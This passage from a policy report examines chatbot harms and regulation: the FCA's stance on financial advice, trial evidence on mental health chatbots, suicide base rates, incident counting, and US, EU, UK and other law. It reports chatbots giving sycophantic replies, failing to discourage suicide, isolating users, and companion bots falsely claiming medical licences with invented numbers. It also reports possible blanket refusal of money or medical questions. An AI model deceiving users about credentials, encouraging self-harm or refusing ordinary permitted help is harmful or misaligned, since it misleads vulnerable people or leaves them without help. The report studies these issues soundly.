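British regulators and politicians have argued about this gap in detail. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK financial firms, regulates activities such as giving investment advice, whatever kind of company carries them out. A bank remains responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, even if another company supplied the software. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA says that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit but that tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it.

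The boundary around regulated financial advice is already hard to draw. OpenAI's personal finance feature gives a general-purpose chatbot access to users' accounts, so its answers can be about as personal as an adviser's. *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026) disputes the FCA's view that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. In September, members of the House of Lords pressed the FCA on whether it should regulate ChatGPT (Hughes, 2026, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*).

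Parliament's Treasury Committee had already concluded in January 2026 that the regulators were doing too little to stop AI from harming consumers, and urged them to abandon a "wait and see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The committee wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee.

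In July, Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, completed a review for its board. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) finds the existing framework sound overall but says that chatbots increasingly hold conversations that resemble regulated advice. About 26% of the consumers surveyed trusted tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. Mills also warns that chatbot makers could start earning money from referrals or paid product placement in their answers. They might then do much the same work as regulated firms without the same duties to customers.

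Mills recommends that within three to six months the FCA study how people use general-purpose chatbots for help with money and what harm this causes. The FCA could then clarify its guidance, ask the government to change the boundary or leave things as they are. He also recommends continuous monitoring for evidence of harm, which would begin to supply the missing data on losses.

The FCA has so far chosen the lighter options. In an October speech its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", but set no deadline. EconoTimes reports that the FCA was taking up six of Mills's seven recommendations in its existing work. The FCA also published examples of how firms use AI, including how they test results across groups of customers and decide who is responsible. The examples go some way towards the guidance the committee wanted, but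 add no new requirements. A few days later the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, stressed that the regulator would not push for a change in the law, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

Disclaimers would address a real misunderstanding. The FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Among the younger respondents, 44% wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. In a larger survey, only 40% of consumers knew they would have no formal recourse over investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot. But a general warning would neither show the ISA saver which figure was wrong nor compensate them.

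Stricter rules would also have drawbacks. If chatbot makers needed authorisation for their products to answer personal questions about money, some would probably make them refuse. According to Mills, only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, and about £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. A saver who moves £10,000 from an account paying 1% to one paying 4% gains £300 a year before tax, well over the £80 lost in the ISA example.

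The balance may change as chatbots begin to carry out transactions. Mills concludes that existing rules work well while AI assists or recommends, but come under pressure once it prepares transactions for approval or acts alone within agreed limits. His own findings cast doubt on the first claim, because general-purpose chatbots already make recommendations that leave users with little or no recourse. He is probably right that acting alone is riskier, since the user no longer approves each payment and so loses a chance to catch a mistake. In the larger survey, 20% of consumers said they would probably or definitely use such a tool. The FCA followed in November with a statement on AI agents, telling firms to communicate transparently with customers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*).

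## Do chatbots do more harm than good, and how could anyone tell?

Nobody yet knows whether chatbots prevent more deaths and illness than they cause. Randomised studies have found modest benefits from some therapy chatbots and a small social harm from everyday use of ChatGPT, but none was large enough to detect an effect on suicide. We cannot answer the question from lists of incidents either, because they do not show how many people use chatbots without coming to harm, or what would have happened to the victims if they had never used one. They also omit cases that nobody reports, including those in which a chatbot helped someone.

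### Expected suicides among a billion users

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 8.9 people in every 100,000 died by suicide in 2021, according to UN News (2025). ChatGPT came out the following year, so this rate can serve as a rough baseline for a world without it. Rounding the rate to 9 gives:

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000

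If OpenAI's users resemble the rest of the world, about 108,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or about 2,100 a week, even if its chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many would have used it in their last days, and some would have told it about their despair. Such deaths would occur even if chatbots were saving lives, so a death soon after a conversation about suicide is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed.

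A transcript in which a chatbot encourages someone to die is evidence about that person's death, regardless of the base rate of suicide among users. But it cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides.

A 1% change in suicides among these users would mean 1,080 more or fewer deaths a year. An increase of that size would be many times the number of deaths that have led to lawsuits, while after a decrease nobody could name the people who survived. The known cases are compatible with either. National statistics would probably miss both, because 1,080 deaths are 0.15% of the 727,000 suicides that WHO estimates for 2021. The global rate fell by about 1%, from 9.0 to 8.9, between 2019 and 2021, according to *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), a summary by the International Association for Suicide Prevention.

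The records are also poor. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* reports that only 86 of the 183 countries it covers have death records good enough to use directly, and that officials often record suicides as accidents or deaths of undetermined intent. A randomised trial would avoid some of these problems, but it would need to follow about 18 million people in each of two groups for a year. That is the size required for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise from such a low rate, at the usual standard of statistical significance.

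The figure of 108,000 assumes that users resemble the general population. WHO's regional rates would give anywhere from 48,000 deaths, at the Eastern Mediterranean's 4.0 per 100,000, to 138,000, at Africa's 11.5. Users are probably younger and richer than the average person, and people in distress may use chatbots more than others do. The global rate also includes small children, who rarely have accounts. Correcting for these differences could change the figure a great deal, but a small rise or fall would be as hard to detect among 48,000 deaths as among 108,000.

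### Whether chatbots cause the harm

In August 2026, JCOTS, the Virginia commission, found growing evidence that chatbot use is correlated with emotional harm, but little evidence that particular design features cause such harm across the population. Most studies used small or unrepresentative samples and lasted days or weeks, and the products kept changing. In one experiment it cites, however, which used a representative sample of 3,000 people, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives and found dealing with other people more of an effort.

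*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of companion chatbots so far, followed users of Character.AI for about a year. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users and later surveyed 439 of them again. Those who remained heavily engaged with chatbots had slightly lower well-being at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their initial well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained most of the link.

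The study doesn't establish that chatbots replaced friends. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so someone may have lost touch with friends first and then turned to Character.AI. The effects were tiny, at two or three hundredths of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ from one another. People who answered the second survey had been less happy at the start than those who dropped out, and had used chatbots less intensively. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but no adjustment can fully make up for the missing answers.

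Random assignment gives better evidence of cause. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. Emotional state and overall well-being did not change measurably.

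This is fairly good evidence that ordinary use of ChatGPT makes people slightly lonelier. About 84% of the participants used it mainly for productivity, so the effect does not depend on treating a chatbot as a friend. But everyone knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up AI may make an effort to see friends. The participants had also agreed to stop using AI in return for $40 a week, and someone who relied heavily on a chatbot for support might have refused that offer.

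A more affectionate chatbot doesn't seem to bring lasting benefits. In an experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people felt slightly better after talking to an AI that sought a relationship with them than after talking to one that avoided it. This difference shrank over repeated sessions, and the relationship-seeking AI did not improve people's well-being in the long run.

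Averages like these can hide severe harm to a few people. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm 120,000 of its 1.2 billion users, but a trial with 625 participants would most likely include no one who was seriously harmed.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

The evidence of benefit is strongest for chatbots designed for therapy. Researchers at Dartmouth College ran the first clinical trial of one that used generative AI, called Therabot. They used Meta advertisements to recruit 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned each person to use Therabot or join a waiting list (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health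 Benefits* (2025).

Therabot may not have caused all of that fall. People tend to sign up for treatment when they feel worst, and many then improve without it. Researchers can subtract this improvement by comparing Therabot users with people on the waiting list, but a waiting list is easy to beat because people on it know they are getting nothing yet and may put off looking for other help. The trial therefore supports using Therabot over waiting, but does not show how it compares with a therapist or with ChatGPT.

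Results without a comparison group can look much better than they are. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used a model from Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. Depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, a large drop, although 57% of participants were in a group that did not respond. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the drop was due to the chatbot. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a student well-being app called Flourish, loneliness fell over the semester whether or not students had the app. The app accounted for a further fall of only about 0.03 standard deviations.

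*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines the results of controlled studies of chatbots that offer this therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. Across ten studies with 1,301 participants, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations compared with the control groups, so the average user ended up less depressed than about two-thirds of the people in a control group. However, the results varied considerably between studies, and eight studies of anxiety found practically no effect.

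A more encouraging result on anxiety has since come from *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026), which tested a chatbot from the company Kai.ai. The chatbot reduced anxiety in young adults but did not help with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. The researchers thought it best suited to early intervention or to supplementing other care. According to a press release on EurekAlert!, a human support team was available around the clock and was alerted when the system detected acute distress. Most people who confide in a chatbot do not have that human backup.

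For most people, the realistic alternative to a therapy app is a general-purpose chatbot they already use. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or a group that only filled in questionnaires. The groups did not differ significantly in depression or anxiety. A pilot of this size could easily miss a moderate benefit, so the result does not prove that the therapy chatbot was useless. Kuta and colleagues call for a larger and longer trial.

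Trials of therapy chatbots also tend to exclude people at high risk, so they reveal little about users like those in the lawsuits.

### Help in a crisis, and the alternatives

Some people say a chatbot got them through a crisis. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to one, usually ChatGPT. Four had been actively suicidal. More often, the person had fallen out with someone close, or an existing condition had got worse. Afterwards, 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One described the chatbot as "a life-saving bridge" at a time when nothing else was available. None of the 53 called a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending it.

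We should take these accounts as seriously as the families' accounts of deaths, and be as careful about generalising from them. The researchers recruited through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, which may have attracted people with good experiences to report, and the sample could not include anyone who had died. Some participants might have called their therapist in the morning even without the chatbot. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes one of the chatbots.

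The results were more mixed in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About 75% often found it helpful, and 3% often found it harmful. Yet 54% had experienced at least one kind of dangerous behaviour, such as a chatbot discouraging them from talking to other people or reinforcing an unfounded belief.

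People who had been suicidal in the past year reported about the same benefits as the others, but more dangerous replies and more reliance on the chatbot. They may have raised riskier subjects, or been more likely to notice or remember bad replies. Their ratings could also leave out some harms, such as a delusion that a chatbot has reinforced.

Whether a chatbot does good depends partly on what the person would have done instead. Wu and colleagues compared medical advice from AI with no advice, but most people in this survey had other options. About 71% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for choosing AI was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62%), while 31% said they could not afford professional help.

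People who confide in a chatbot would not necessarily have talked to a friend or a doctor otherwise. Someone who is afraid of being a burden might have told nobody, and for that person a chatbot could be worse than a good friend but still better than telling nobody. For someone who would have phoned a friend, the same chatbot could do harm just by making the call seem unnecessary.

In the survey, users had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted if a chatbot had suggested talking to a friend or relative. The survey found no link between suggesting professional or crisis support and contacting a professional. The first result may mean that chatbots can lead people back to human help, but it is only a correlation. Chatbots may suggest friends mainly to people who have mentioned having some.

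### How researchers count incidents

Most public counts of AI incidents come from news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines two such collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor. Both over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or private harms. A count may rise because chatbots have become more dangerous, because more people are using them, or because journalists have become more interested in them.

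Raw incident counts can be very misleading. Mengesha and colleagues searched for conversations in which an American sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one incident remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, 12 entries for 2025 supposedly represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these instances came from two entries about broad problems, one of them based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

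The researchers therefore estimated the harm another way. They estimated that 34 million Americans used chatbots each week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, as OpenAI had estimated for ChatGPT. They used OpenAI's safety tests to estimate that 60% of replies in these conversations were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

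| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

Mengesha and colleagues classify this trend as "Mitigating", meaning that each conversation has become safer while more people are exposed. They give this classification a probability of only 59%, because the inputs are so uncertain.

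The yearly totals don't show how much changed during 2025. On the same assumptions, chatbots gave bad replies in about 31,000 conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025, although the number of users had grown sevenfold. If the assumptions are right, the increase in total harm had been reversed by then.

But nearly all the safety data come from OpenAI. The calculation applies ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot, including companion apps, which did far worse than ChatGPT in simulated crises. OpenAI also measured the share of bad replies in deliberately challenging conversations, so the estimate of 4 million is probably too high. And many people who receive a reply that fails to discourage suicide will come to no harm.

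Researchers can find some of the missing cases by asking for them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examines 185 reports from people who said chatbot use had damaged their own mental health or that of a friend or relative. The reports often described isolation, broken relationships, hospital admissions and lost jobs, few of which would make the news. Four described suicides. Because people chose whether to take part, the reports show what kinds of harm to look for but not how common they are.

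### What reporting duties and access to data would add

Mengesha and colleagues find that existing duties to report AI incidents would fill few of these gaps. The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems and the most capable general-purpose models, but it does not require the authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law on frontier AI and a similar New York law that takes effect in 2027 apply to a handful of developers. They cover catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over AI, so one person's suicide would not have to be reported.

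A broader reporting duty could produce standard definitions, remove duplicates and give investigators the whole conversation instead of the parts that lawyers quote. But companies can only report what they know, and OpenAI can't tell whether someone who stopped writing died, recovered or switched to another chatbot. A coroner investigating a death may never see the conversation. More reports also wouldn't show how many people use chatbots or what effect the alternatives have.

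Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and data from the companies to study harms this private. JCOTS makes a similar case, noting that a lack of public data delayed action on social media for years. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) shows what such data can reveal by linking the conversations of 766 people to their answers on a depression questionnaire. Those with at least moderate symptoms talked to ChatGPT more about loneliness and mental health, often late at night, but it did not refer them to professionals more often than it referred the other participants.

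The same study shows why researchers need to know how people are doing outside the chat, as well as what they say in it. Given one person with such symptoms and one without, a program that analysed their language could pick out the one with symptoms only 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Companies could learn the most by randomising changes to their own products. Suppose OpenAI introduced a new response to suicidal messages for half its users, chosen at random, a month before the rest. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.8 million people if the estimate still holds. With that many people, OpenAI could detect even a small difference between the two groups in how often users returned in distress or reported in a follow-up survey that they had found help.

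Measuring deaths among chatbot users would require linking their accounts to death records. That would mean using very private conversations, and many users would object. Health researchers already handle a similar problem by removing names from medical records and analysing them in secure facilities. Chat logs are harder to anonymise because people name their relatives, employers and towns in conversation.

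## Which existing rules apply, and what do they leave uncovered?

Whether an existing law applies to a chatbot depends mostly on what its maker claims about it, and much less on the advice it gives. In the United States, a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device, and its maker must follow the rules for devices. Companies that offer general-purpose chatbots have so far mostly escaped those rules, even if millions of people ask the chatbots about their depression.

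Suppose a man who takes a blood thinner to prevent strokes asks a general-purpose chatbot about bruises on his arms, and it tells him to stop taking the drug. He does, and two weeks later he has a stroke. If a doctor had carelessly given him this advice, he could complain to the state medical board, which could revoke the doctor's license. He could try suing the chatbot's maker, but it is unclear whether any regulator had the power to prevent the advice or could punish the company for it.

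### How intended use decides what counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software. Under federal law, a product is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the FDA may then ask the company for evidence of performance before sale, a design that manages the risks, and reports once the product is in use.

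A company's stated intention does not settle whether its chatbot is a medical device. According to the law firm Cooley's *AI Chatbots' Medical Claims Draw Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026), the FDA can also consider the product's design, its advertising and how people use it. Cooley cites a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves, in which a federal court held that a manufacturer's denial that it meant to sell a device was not enough. On this view, a disclaimer does not change a chatbot's legal status, and a regulator may use it as evidence that the company knew the law.

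In practice, though, many products fall outside FDA regulation because of how they are labelled. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease, as slides from the FDA explain. The agency also has a policy of not regulating low-risk wellness products, which it kept in 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026). A company can therefore avoid FDA review by advertising an app for stress instead of for an anxiety disorder, although the app might hold the same conversations either way. The FDA has acknowledged that most digital mental health products are sold as wellness apps that it has neither reviewed nor authorised.

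Reason argues that this is appropriate because mental health chatbots offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises and don't claim to treat any particular condition. That description fits an app that teaches breathing exercises, but not a chatbot that tells a particular patient to stop taking a particular drug. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that even lower-risk software can come under FDA oversight if its functions suggest clinical decision-making.

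The evidence of intended use is mixed for the chatbot that advised the man with the bruises. Its maker offers it for any task and probably warns that it is no substitute for a doctor. But if the maker also promotes it for health questions and invites users to add their medical records, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the FDA could argue that the company intends a medical use. Cooley noted in June 2026 that state attorneys general, rather than the FDA, had done most of the enforcement so far.

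### What the FDA changed in 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on clinical decision support software, which helps people make medical decisions. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document specifically mentions AI, and that the FDA, unusually, made the changes without asking for public comment.

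The changes were modest for chatbots. The FDA relaxed its oversight of some wellness products that measure things like blood glucose, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). It also relaxed its approach to some software for doctors. Congress had already excluded decision-support software from the device rules if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with ordinary medical information and make recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to check the reasons for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

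Software that gives a doctor one specific answer still fails these conditions. But in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, the FDA says it will not enforce the device rules when only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy does not cover urgent decisions. For example, it can cover a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble for a doctor, but not one that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours.

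None of this applies to chatbots for patients. In the same guidance, the FDA says that software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. A program that advised the man's doctor to stop the blood thinner might therefore fall outside the rules, while one that gave the man the same advice would not. The distinction makes sense, because the doctor would know why the man was taking the drug.

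This seems to cover the example exactly, but only if the company intends its software for such recommendations, and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can still deny that intention. The FDA also says it will follow its existing policies of not enforcing the rules for some patient software, and its guidance is not legally binding. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

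The FDA has not authorised any chatbot that uses generative AI to treat a mental disorder. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) found none among the 1,614 entries on the agency's list of AI devices in late September. An app company publishes that page, but *Worst Pills, Best Pills* (2026), published by the consumer group Public Citizen, also reported in February that the FDA had approved no AI psychotherapy chatbot. The FDA has cleared some digital treatments, including a prescription product in July for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, but that product is not a conversational AI.

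The FDA has begun to consider what rules generative AI needs. In November 2025 its advisers discussed mental health devices, which the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines as products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper sets out a scale of how independently software acts, from giving neutral information to acting on its own. The FDA would also consider how serious a wrong output could be.

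Advice to stop a blood thinner would rank high for seriousness but fairly low for independence, because the man decides whether to follow it. This ranking may understate the danger if he trusts the chatbot as he would a doctor. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA lists unclear boundaries around intended use among the risks, but the paper proposes no change in policy. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November.

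### Professional licensing and the "psychiatrist" on Character.AI

Legislators wrote licensing laws for people. A chatbot has no licence that a licensing board could revoke, so the most the board can usually do is ask a court to restrain the company that provides it.

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI, on 1 May 2026. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The petition says users had already interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

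The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could assess him for medication, she allegedly replied that this was within her remit as a doctor. She claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to hold a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number.

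Pennsylvania relies on its decades-old Medical Practice Act, which bars anyone without a licence from practising medicine, claiming to practise it or using a title that implies a licence. The state does not have to show that the chatbot Emilie injured anyone, so it can act before a patient is harmed. It wants a court order to stop Character.AI's chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and giving medical advice, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*.

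Character.AI replies that users create its characters, that the characters are fictional, and that the site tells people not to rely on them for professional advice. The allegations remain unproven, and Newsday (2026) reports that they also raise the question of whether software can practise medicine at all. OpenAI has made a similar point about law in its dispute with Nippon Life, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person.

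Pennsylvania's case looks strongest on the false licence, because the state can prove that claim from a transcript without settling whether a computer can practise medicine. It may be able to bring more such cases. *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reports that Spotlight PA reporters tried 10 popular companion and role-playing chatbots, and characters on five sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Replika at first declined to give medical advice, but it also gave a licence number after the reporter told it that it was a doctor.

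In the same test, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed, so a ruling against false credentials would not affect them. The man who stopped taking his blood thinner could have been talking to a chatbot that said it was an AI. To help people like him, a court would have to accept the broader argument that giving such advice is itself practicing medicine.

That argument has some support from the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C., who warned 13 technology companies in December 2025 that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal. But if the argument is right, it is unclear how far the law would reach. Pennsylvania defines medicine as an art and science that aims to cure diseases and preserve health. Read literally, this could cover a health website or a relative's advice about an illness, so a court would need some way to separate general information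 from treatment.

Some states have passed new laws instead of waiting for courts to decide. Delaware has barred AI systems from using titles such as "doctor". Seven other states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

### Privacy and consumer protection law

Privacy law controls what a company does with the man's messages, not whether the chatbot's answers are right, and the protection it gives has gaps. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health care providers, insurers and the businesses that handle data for them. It protects what he tells his doctor about the bruises, but generally not what he types into a chatbot he uses on his own. Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, note that sensitive ChatGPT conversations have already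 appeared in Google search results.

Consumer protection law prohibits companies in every field from misleading their customers. It works well when a company has made a claim that a regulator can test, as the Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay showed. It is much weaker against a company that warned customers its chatbot could make mistakes.

A regulator could argue that the answer itself misled the man, or that it is unfair to sell a product that gives such answers. The attorneys general made a similar argument in their December letter, which warned that misleading and manipulative chatbot messages violate state laws. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* (2026) advises companies to consider whether a chatbot seems to provide a professional service, based on its answers as well as its marketing.

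### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that an outside body must assess. As in the United States, the maker's intended purpose determines whether software is a medical device. The Act also lists other high-risk uses, such as assessing whether someone qualifies for a loan or public benefits, pricing health insurance, prioritising emergency calls and helping judges apply the law.

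This list mostly covers decisions that institutions make about people, and generally leaves out advice that people seek for themselves. An AI system that helps a judge decide an eviction case is high-risk, and so is a bank's credit-scoring system. The list does not include a chatbot that tells the tenant there is no defence, or one that tells someone where to put their savings. The case of the man with the blood thinner would also fall outside the list, unless the maker had given the chatbot a medical purpose.

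The Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, and it bans some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. Makers of general-purpose models must document how the models work and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Bockting and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they say that the Act leaves commercial chatbots unregulated. They also argue that it overlooks mental health.

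But the complaint is largely right about advice. The man knew he was talking to an AI, and he would not have learned from a summary of the training data that he should keep taking his medicine. Frequent bad medical advice from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is arguably a large-scale risk, but the Act sets no standard for how accurate the advice must be.

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The delay matters less for general-purpose chatbots than for specialised products, because most of what people ask general-purpose chatbots would not count as high-risk anyway.

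### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law, so users have to rely on older laws. In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, and the law firm AWO examined how well these would protect people in four hypothetical cases. One involved a well-being chatbot that failed to notice a user getting worse, and another a legal assistant that gave wrong advice on housing or benefits claims. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) reports that in all four cases it was hard to find any effective way for the user to get redress.

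Some of the stronger laws do not apply. In the UK, a chatbot is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so one sold for "wellbeing or emotional support" would probably not count. The man with the blood thinner would have the same problem in the UK as in the United States.

If he sued, he would need evidence. UK data protection law entitles him to general information about how the company uses his data, but not to an explanation of why the chatbot told him to stop the drug. He would often also have to show that the company fell below the expected standard of care, and nobody has clearly defined that standard for chatbots. When a doctor gives bad advice, other doctors can testify about what they would have done, but it is much less clear what a careful chatbot company would have done, since even the best models sometimes hallucinate.

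Smakman adds that the law leaves users to spot mistakes, although these products encourage trust. A court might even count the man's trust against him if it thought he should have checked with a pharmacist. Emotional harm is even harder to fit into existing law.

Smakman works for the institute, and the cases are hypothetical, so British courts might be more generous than the lawyers expect. But the uncertainty is itself a barrier, because few people, particularly those who have just had a stroke, will pay a lawyer to find out whether a new kind of claim can succeed.

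### Australia, India and China

Australia's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, and India's medical device rules also rely heavily on intended use, which is the purpose a maker gives its software. In either country, the maker of a general-purpose chatbot could defend itself much as it would in the United States. The Indian government's AI guidelines of November 2025 favoured applying existing laws over passing a separate AI law.

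China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the general public whatever their stated purpose, so they avoid the problem of intended use. They make providers responsible for the content their services generate. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. But the measures are largely about political control, so a chatbot could satisfy the censors and still give dangerous advice about a blood thinner.

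### Whether enforcing general law would be enough

Some lawyers think the main problem is weak enforcement. Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* argues that licensing and consumer protection laws probably already apply to AI in health care much as they do to people. Cooley thinks the FDA already has more than enough power to regulate chatbots that diagnose or recommend treatment, but has held back for lack of time and resources. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws* welcomes the state's suit as an example of enforcing the law whatever technology is used to break it.

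One advantage of this view is that officials can use existing laws now, without waiting for a legislature to pass new ones. Another is that a broad ban on deception will still apply when companies replace chatbots with something else. The view is convincing for chatbots that pose as doctors, because a company should not need a new law to know that letting its product invent a licence number is wrong.

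It is less convincing about ordinary advice. Pennsylvania's investigator found Emilie by typing one word into a search box. To catch a chatbot giving bad advice about blood thinners, he would have to know which question to ask, and the chatbot might answer correctly when he tried. Emilie's credentials were also plainly false, whereas doctors sometimes disagree about whether medical advice is right.

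Enforcement alone would also not establish how good companies' answers have to be. If the FDA decided that a general-purpose chatbot is a medical device, it would then have to decide what evidence to require for a product that can discuss any illness, and how many dangerous answers are too many. As with financial advice, some companies might make their chatbots refuse medical questions, which would hurt people who have no doctor to ask.

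The table lists the main laws, what brings a chatbot under each one, and what each leaves out.

| Setting | Law | Trigger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and therapy, US | Medical device law | The maker intends the product to diagnose, treat or prevent disease | Wellness apps and general-purpose chatbots mostly go unreviewed |
| Health and therapy, US | Professional licensing | Practising medicine, or claiming to be licensed | Unclear for a chatbot that gives advice but claims no licence |
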